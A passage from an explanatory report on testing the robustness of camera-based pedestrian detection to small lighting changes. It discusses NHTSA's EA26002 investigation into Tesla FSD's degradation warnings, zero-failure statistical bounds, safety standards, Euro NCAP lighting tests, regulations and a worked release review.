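The car can check more directly by running the detector again on slightly darker and brighter copies of the frame. In the earlier hypothetical test with 1,000 pedestrians, this check would flag the 60 pedestrians whose detection result changed. It would catch 25 of the 95 pedestrians missed at normal exposure, or 26%, and 42% of its flags would be misses.

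The other 35 flags are also useful because they identify people whom the model detects now but could miss after the next small exposure change. An image-quality check cannot give this warning. But producing the flags takes four extra network runs per frame, and false boxes that come and go would add more flags. This method would also fail to flag the 70 pedestrians whom the model misses at every exposure.

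### The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

A US investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) also centres on late or missing warnings. FSD relies on cameras alone and can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to supervise it. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system meant to recognise when the cameras' view is inadequate and warn the driver.

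The US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened its investigation in 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, which lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002, in a 2026 document of the same title.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | Fatal crash |
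| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to degradation detection |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens the investigation: four crashes, 2,410,002 vehicles |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to EA26002: nine crashes, one of them fatal, 3,203,754 vehicles |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA extends the deadline for eight of them to 23 September |

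The alleged defect has become more specific. In 2024, the allegation was that FSD's controls failed to react appropriately to reduced visibility. It is now that FSD fails to detect when its perception is degraded and to warn the driver appropriately. The current allegation concerns the monitor, so FSD could have this defect even if no camera could have seen the road in those conditions.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In Tesla's responses, the agency found more crashes with the same problem, and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. There is no published figure for how long before the crash the alerts came. If it was one second, a car at 30 m/s had 30 metres left, a fifth of the distance it would cover during a 5-second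 handover.

According to NHTSA, Tesla's own analysis found that the later update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This does not establish that the update would have prevented any of the three, and Tesla does not claim that it might have affected the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

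Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not establish a failure rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is analysing six more incidents. A crash count also omits cases where a warning came too late but the driver noticed the danger anyway.

The record supports a finding that FSD failed in glare, fog and dust and that its warnings came late or not at all, but it does not show that small image changes caused any of the crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as only those conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera, so the investigation is almost by definition about degraded visibility.

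Sensitivity could still have contributed, for instance if thin fog left a vehicle ahead barely detectable and a small exposure change then made the model lose it. NHTSA has asked for video and vehicle logs from each crash. If raw camera data also exist, engineers could replay them a tenth of a stop darker and brighter to see whether the model detects the lost vehicle again.

### Photon counting and the July requests

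Tesla addresses glare with a technique it calls "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that the technique eliminates camera degradation in glare.

If the term means giving the network raw sensor values, the technique could help with moderate glare. Suppose a pixel on a dark coat collects 100 photoelectrons and one on the wall behind it collects 200. With a read noise of 3 electrons, the difference is 5.6 times its noise. If glare adds 5,000 electrons to both pixels, the difference is only about as large as its noise. Averaging over 100 pairs of pixels raises that ratio to about 10, so a network could still find the edge of the coat. But if each pixel can hold only 10,000 electrons and glare adds 12,000, both pixels fill up and the difference is lost.

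The evidence behind Tesla's claim is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold a presentation on photon counting that includes data from low-visibility situations, arguing that its release would cause substantial competitive harm. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla requested confidentiality for its whole reply to that email, so no public version exists. In December 2025, Tesla also asked for confidential treatment of its answer about 22 reported incidents.

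In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for a technical description of photon counting, the test results, and the hardware and software versions that use it. It also asks Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether the technique would have improved detection.

In other requests, the agency asks for most of the figures needed for a warning budget: the time from when an obscuring condition comes into view until the system detects it, from detection to the driver's alert, from the alert to disengagement, and from the last alert to the crash. It also asks for counts of correct and false alarms for two versions of Tesla's vision failsafe, and details of any changes that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking. Such changes may also have made the system slower to react to real fog or glare.

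One request in the letter is about the "FSD Degraded" alert, which Tesla changed from red to yellow in 2024, when it also removed the chime. A silent yellow message is less irritating when it is false, but a driver who is looking elsewhere may not notice it. Another request is about whether public statements match the system's abilities, including Tesla's claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions".

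The request that attracted the most attention concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. Electrek argues in *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) that the document almost certainly shows radar catching situations that cameras miss, but acknowledges that its contents are unknown. The title does suggest this, but we can't tell from it how often radar helped or whether it would have helped in these nine crashes.

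NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer questions about that document, photon-counting tests and the individual crashes. The deadline for the request about alert timing remained 12 August. News coverage up to early December 2026 reported no recall, no closure of the case and no public answer from Tesla. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which in this case would mean around September 2027.

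*Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, a November 2026 report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, describes the release of Tesla's FSD version 15. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of safety-critical events that require the driver to intervene, but has not explained how it calculated the figure. The release adds a quiet mode with fewer visual and audible notifications, and relaxes attention monitoring in driver profiles that favour higher speeds. It is unclear whether the quiet mode affects visibility warnings. If less attentive drivers need 7 seconds to take over instead of 5, a car at 30 m/s travels another 60 metres before the driver takes over.

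## Deciding whether the evidence is enough for release

An assessor deciding whether to approve a release rarely has one decisive test. The developer submits recordings, flip counts, search results and simulator runs, and must argue that together they show the car is safe enough for its operational design domain. That argument depends on five claims.

| Claim | Acceptable evidence | Disqualifying gap |
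|---|---|---|
| The range of conditions is right | Logs from the intended roads; noise measured on the actual camera | A common condition, such as flickering LED lamps, is missing |
| Tests cover that range | Small exposure and noise steps through the car's own image processor, plus random tests and a search | Average accuracy only, or steps too coarse to include small changes |
| Remaining flips are rare and short | Length of every detection gap, with an upper bound for each light condition | Treating frames as independent, or tuning on the test data |
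| The vehicle tolerates them | Closed-loop runs that keep the recorded timing of the errors | Errors drawn at random from an average miss rate |
| Monitoring catches the rest | Detection rate on known misses, with false alarms and warning times | A monitor tested only in fog and glare |

Good evidence for one claim can't make up for a gap in the evidence for another. Thousands of clean daytime tests don't show how a model will handle a dusk scene that nobody tested, and certificates for recorded frames don't apply to new frames from the next drive. The monitoring claim deserves the most suspicion because a developer can use it to excuse every other weakness. It is also the claim at issue in NHTSA's investigation EA26002.

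The assessor should agree on the pass limits before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could too easily settle on a limit that the detector happens to meet.

### What zero failures can show

If a detector fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is approximately

3 ÷ n,

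because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. One failure raises the 3 to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3.

If 10,000 frames pass without a flip, the upper bound on the flip rate is 0.0003 per frame. At 30 frames per second, that allows about 32 flips an hour.

Even this bound is too optimistic, because neighbouring frames are not independent, and another frame of the same pedestrian adds little evidence. The 10,000 frames amount to less than six minutes of video. If each encounter with a pedestrian lasts five seconds, the video contains about 67, and the bound is 4.5% of encounters.

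An encounter starts when a pedestrian comes within a set distance of the car and ends when the car has passed her. Encounters are a better unit for counting failures than frames, partly because a collision can happen only once per encounter, and partly because the engineer can ignore detection gaps too short to matter. Like frames, encounters in the same drive are not fully independent, so the test needs many separate drives.

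Large fleets need far more evidence than small ones. In the earlier example, 100,000 cars meet 10 million pedestrians a day, and one encounter in 1,000 requires braking. To show that a long gap coincides with needed braking less than once a year, the developer would need about 11 million encounters without a long gap, even if long gaps and the need to brake are independent. The fleet would meet that many pedestrians in little more than a day, but someone would have to find out which ones the detector missed. A few dozen cars with trained drivers need much less evidence, which is a good reason to start with them.

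### Voluntary standards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken. It uses the term "triggering condition" for a circumstance that exposes a performance limit and so leads to dangerous behaviour. The developer has to identify these conditions, evaluate the known hazardous scenarios, and argue that the unknown ones are rare enough. Like lists of edge cases, most lists of triggering conditions would include low sun but could easily leave out the small exposure change caused by a passing van.

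ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies to AI components in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the model, the choice and independence of training and test data, and assurance after the car is on the road. UL 4600 is for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires independent assessment, feedback from cars in service, and a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The standard lists many topics the argument must address but leaves the pass criteria to the developer.

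All three are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

### Euro NCAP's lighting tests

Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, began including robustness in its scores in January 2026. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) describes the rating as voluntary, so a poor score doesn't keep a car off the market.

*Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, gives the reasons for the change. In exploratory tests of four cars, braking performance sometimes dropped sharply when testers added a few traffic cones or a parked car, or slightly rotated the target, even in cars that did well in the standard test. None of the listed variations changed exposure or sensor noise, so the results show that whole cars can be sensitive to small changes, but not how sensitive they are to light.

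Euro NCAP now adds controlled variations, called robustness layers, to its standard scenarios. They account for about 10% of the points for frontal and lane-departure collisions. The lighting layers in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) are darkness at 1 lux, glare from low sun and glare from headlamps. For low sun, the manufacturer only has to show, with real driving data rather than a track test, that the function stays available, meaning it can still detect and classify objects.

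Euro NCAP may ask for a track test of headlamp glare. Its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes a test in which a pedestrian dummy crosses a streetlit road at night. A stationary car with its low beams on faces the test car from the next lane, 1.5 to 2.5 metres beyond the dummy's path. The test car passes unless its result is in the red band. In a 60 km/h test, the red band covers impact speeds above 30 km/h, so a car could hit the dummy at 30 km/h and still pass.

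The standard pedestrian tests cover day and night but include too few runs to measure flips. Euro NCAP randomly selects three combinations of speed and impact point per scenario from the standard range. If the car does worse than its manufacturer predicted in one of them, it can still pass that one by succeeding in two extra runs. A car that failed one run in five at random would pass all three combinations about 80% of the time.

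Palao and colleagues acknowledge that the programme is not fully independent for some perception layers because it relies on manufacturers' data, and that a car with limited robustness can still earn a moderate to good rating. An assessor can reasonably use a good rating as evidence of basic braking performance in the dark, but not of low sensitivity.

### Legal duties

The US rule on automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, dates from May 2024. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, new light vehicles must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph. Major manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply.

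On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the 2029 deadline for automatic emergency braking to 1 September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited preliminary tests in which 2025 vehicle models struggled at high speeds and in low light. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a change, although some trade coverage, including Land Line's *NHTSA*, treats the extension as final. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* explains that the proposal would also add procedures to check that a braking system can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. These procedures may not check whether the system detects degraded sensing, because a camera blinded by the sun may not count as a malfunction.

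In the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group behind UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving says that it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. UN News reports that vehicles must also carry a data recorder, which could help investigators reconstruct a missed detection if it stores enough of the perception output.

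UN News expected the regulation, adopted on 24 June 2026, to enter into force about a month later. Under the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, the regulation takes effect on the specified date, except in countries that have given notice that they disagree or do not intend to apply it. A developer therefore has to check the date and status in each market. A companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has no such direct effect. Countries may incorporate it into their own law, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

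The United States has no federal evaluation programme for autonomous vehicles. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, its proposed voluntary programme, in June 2026.

Neither the three voluntary standards nor the Euro NCAP and US tests set a numerical limit on how much a perception model's output may change after a small change in light or noise. Published accounts of the UN regulation don't mention one either. The developer has to propose a limit, and the assessor has to decide whether it is strict enough.

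### Retesting after a change

Test results apply only to the tested combination of camera, image processing and network. Changing any of them can make the system fail on different pedestrians, even if the total number of failures stays the same or falls. Suppose the old network flips on 60 of 1,000 pedestrians and a retrained one flips on 50. If only 20 of those 50 were among the original 60, retraining has fixed 40 flips and introduced 30 new ones. To find those 30, the engineer has to compare the two networks' results for each pedestrian.

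| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained network | All detection tests, the failure search, closed-loop runs and monitor calibration |
| New camera, lens or supplier | Noise and flare measurements, then new drives and all the tests above |
| Tone curve or denoising | Replay of all raw recordings through the new processor, then all tests that depend on detections |
| Automatic exposure | New drives or a calibrated simulation, because old recordings keep the old exposures |
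| Compressed weights or a new chip | Replay on the new hardware, and any certificates |
| Detection threshold, suppression limit or tracker | Gap lengths recalculated from stored raw boxes and scores, closed-loop runs and monitor calibration |
| New roads or hours of operation | Condition logs, and encounters in the new conditions |

Raw recordings save much of this work because a new network can process recordings from old drives overnight. But once developers have used failures on those recordings to improve the network, the recordings are no longer independent evidence. The developer should therefore reserve some recordings for the assessor alone.

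### A worked review

A hypothetical developer wants to put a pedestrian detector in 50 cars with trained safety drivers. The cars will drive on city streets at up to 50 km/h by day, at dusk and on lit streets at night.

The developer and the assessor agreed in advance to count a detection gap as long if it exceeds 0.2 seconds while the pedestrian is within 30 metres. At 50 km/h the car travels 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds, which is within the 3-metre margin the planner leaves by braking earlier than it has to. They also agreed that the 95% upper bound on the rate of long gaps must be no higher than one in 1,000 encounters in each light condition. If each car meets 100 pedestrians a day and one encounter in 1,000 requires braking, then at that limit a long gap would coincide with a need to brake about once in 200 days, with the safety driver as backup. This assumes that long gaps are no more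 common when braking is needed.

The developer replayed each recorded encounter at the normal exposure, a tenth of a stop darker, and a tenth of a stop brighter. An encounter failed if any of the three versions had a long gap.

| Light | Encounters | Long gaps | 95% upper bound | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 6,000 | 0 | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Dusk | 900 | 0 | 0.33% | 0.10% |
| Night | 4,000 | 1 | 0.12% | 0.10% |

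The developer's summary pools all 10,900 encounters and gives a bound of 0.04%, which would pass. Most of those encounters were in daylight, so the pooled figure doesn't show how little testing took place at dusk.

Other parts of the submission are sound. The logs match the planned routes, and the noise settings come from measurements of the actual camera. A lighting search found one failure region, which covers about 0.01% of encounters and causes gaps of only 0.1 seconds. In 500 closed-loop runs with gaps of up to 0.2 seconds, the car never hit a pedestrian.

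The monitor is much weaker. It raised an alarm in 5 of 40 known long gaps, so the assessor does not rely on it to catch missed pedestrians, although it may still be useful in fog.

After the tests, the camera supplier changed the tone curve to brighten shadows. The developer replayed 200 encounters with the new setting and found no long gaps. With so few encounters, the upper bound on the rate of long gaps is still 1.5%, fifteen times the limit.

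The assessor refuses the release, mainly because of the tone curve. The evidence is for a car that the developer no longer plans to use. Replaying all 10,900 encounters through the new processor would fix this with little effort. If the daytime encounters stay clean and the closed-loop runs still pass, the assessor will approve the 50 cars for daylight only.

The dusk tests need at least 3,000 clean encounters in total. For night driving, the developer first has to explain the one long gap. If the developer retrains the network to fix it, the tests for all three light conditions have to be repeated, with new drives for the night tests. If the network stays the same, the two sides have to agree on a new number of night encounters before testing resumes, because adding encounters until the bound passes would make the 95% figure meaningless.
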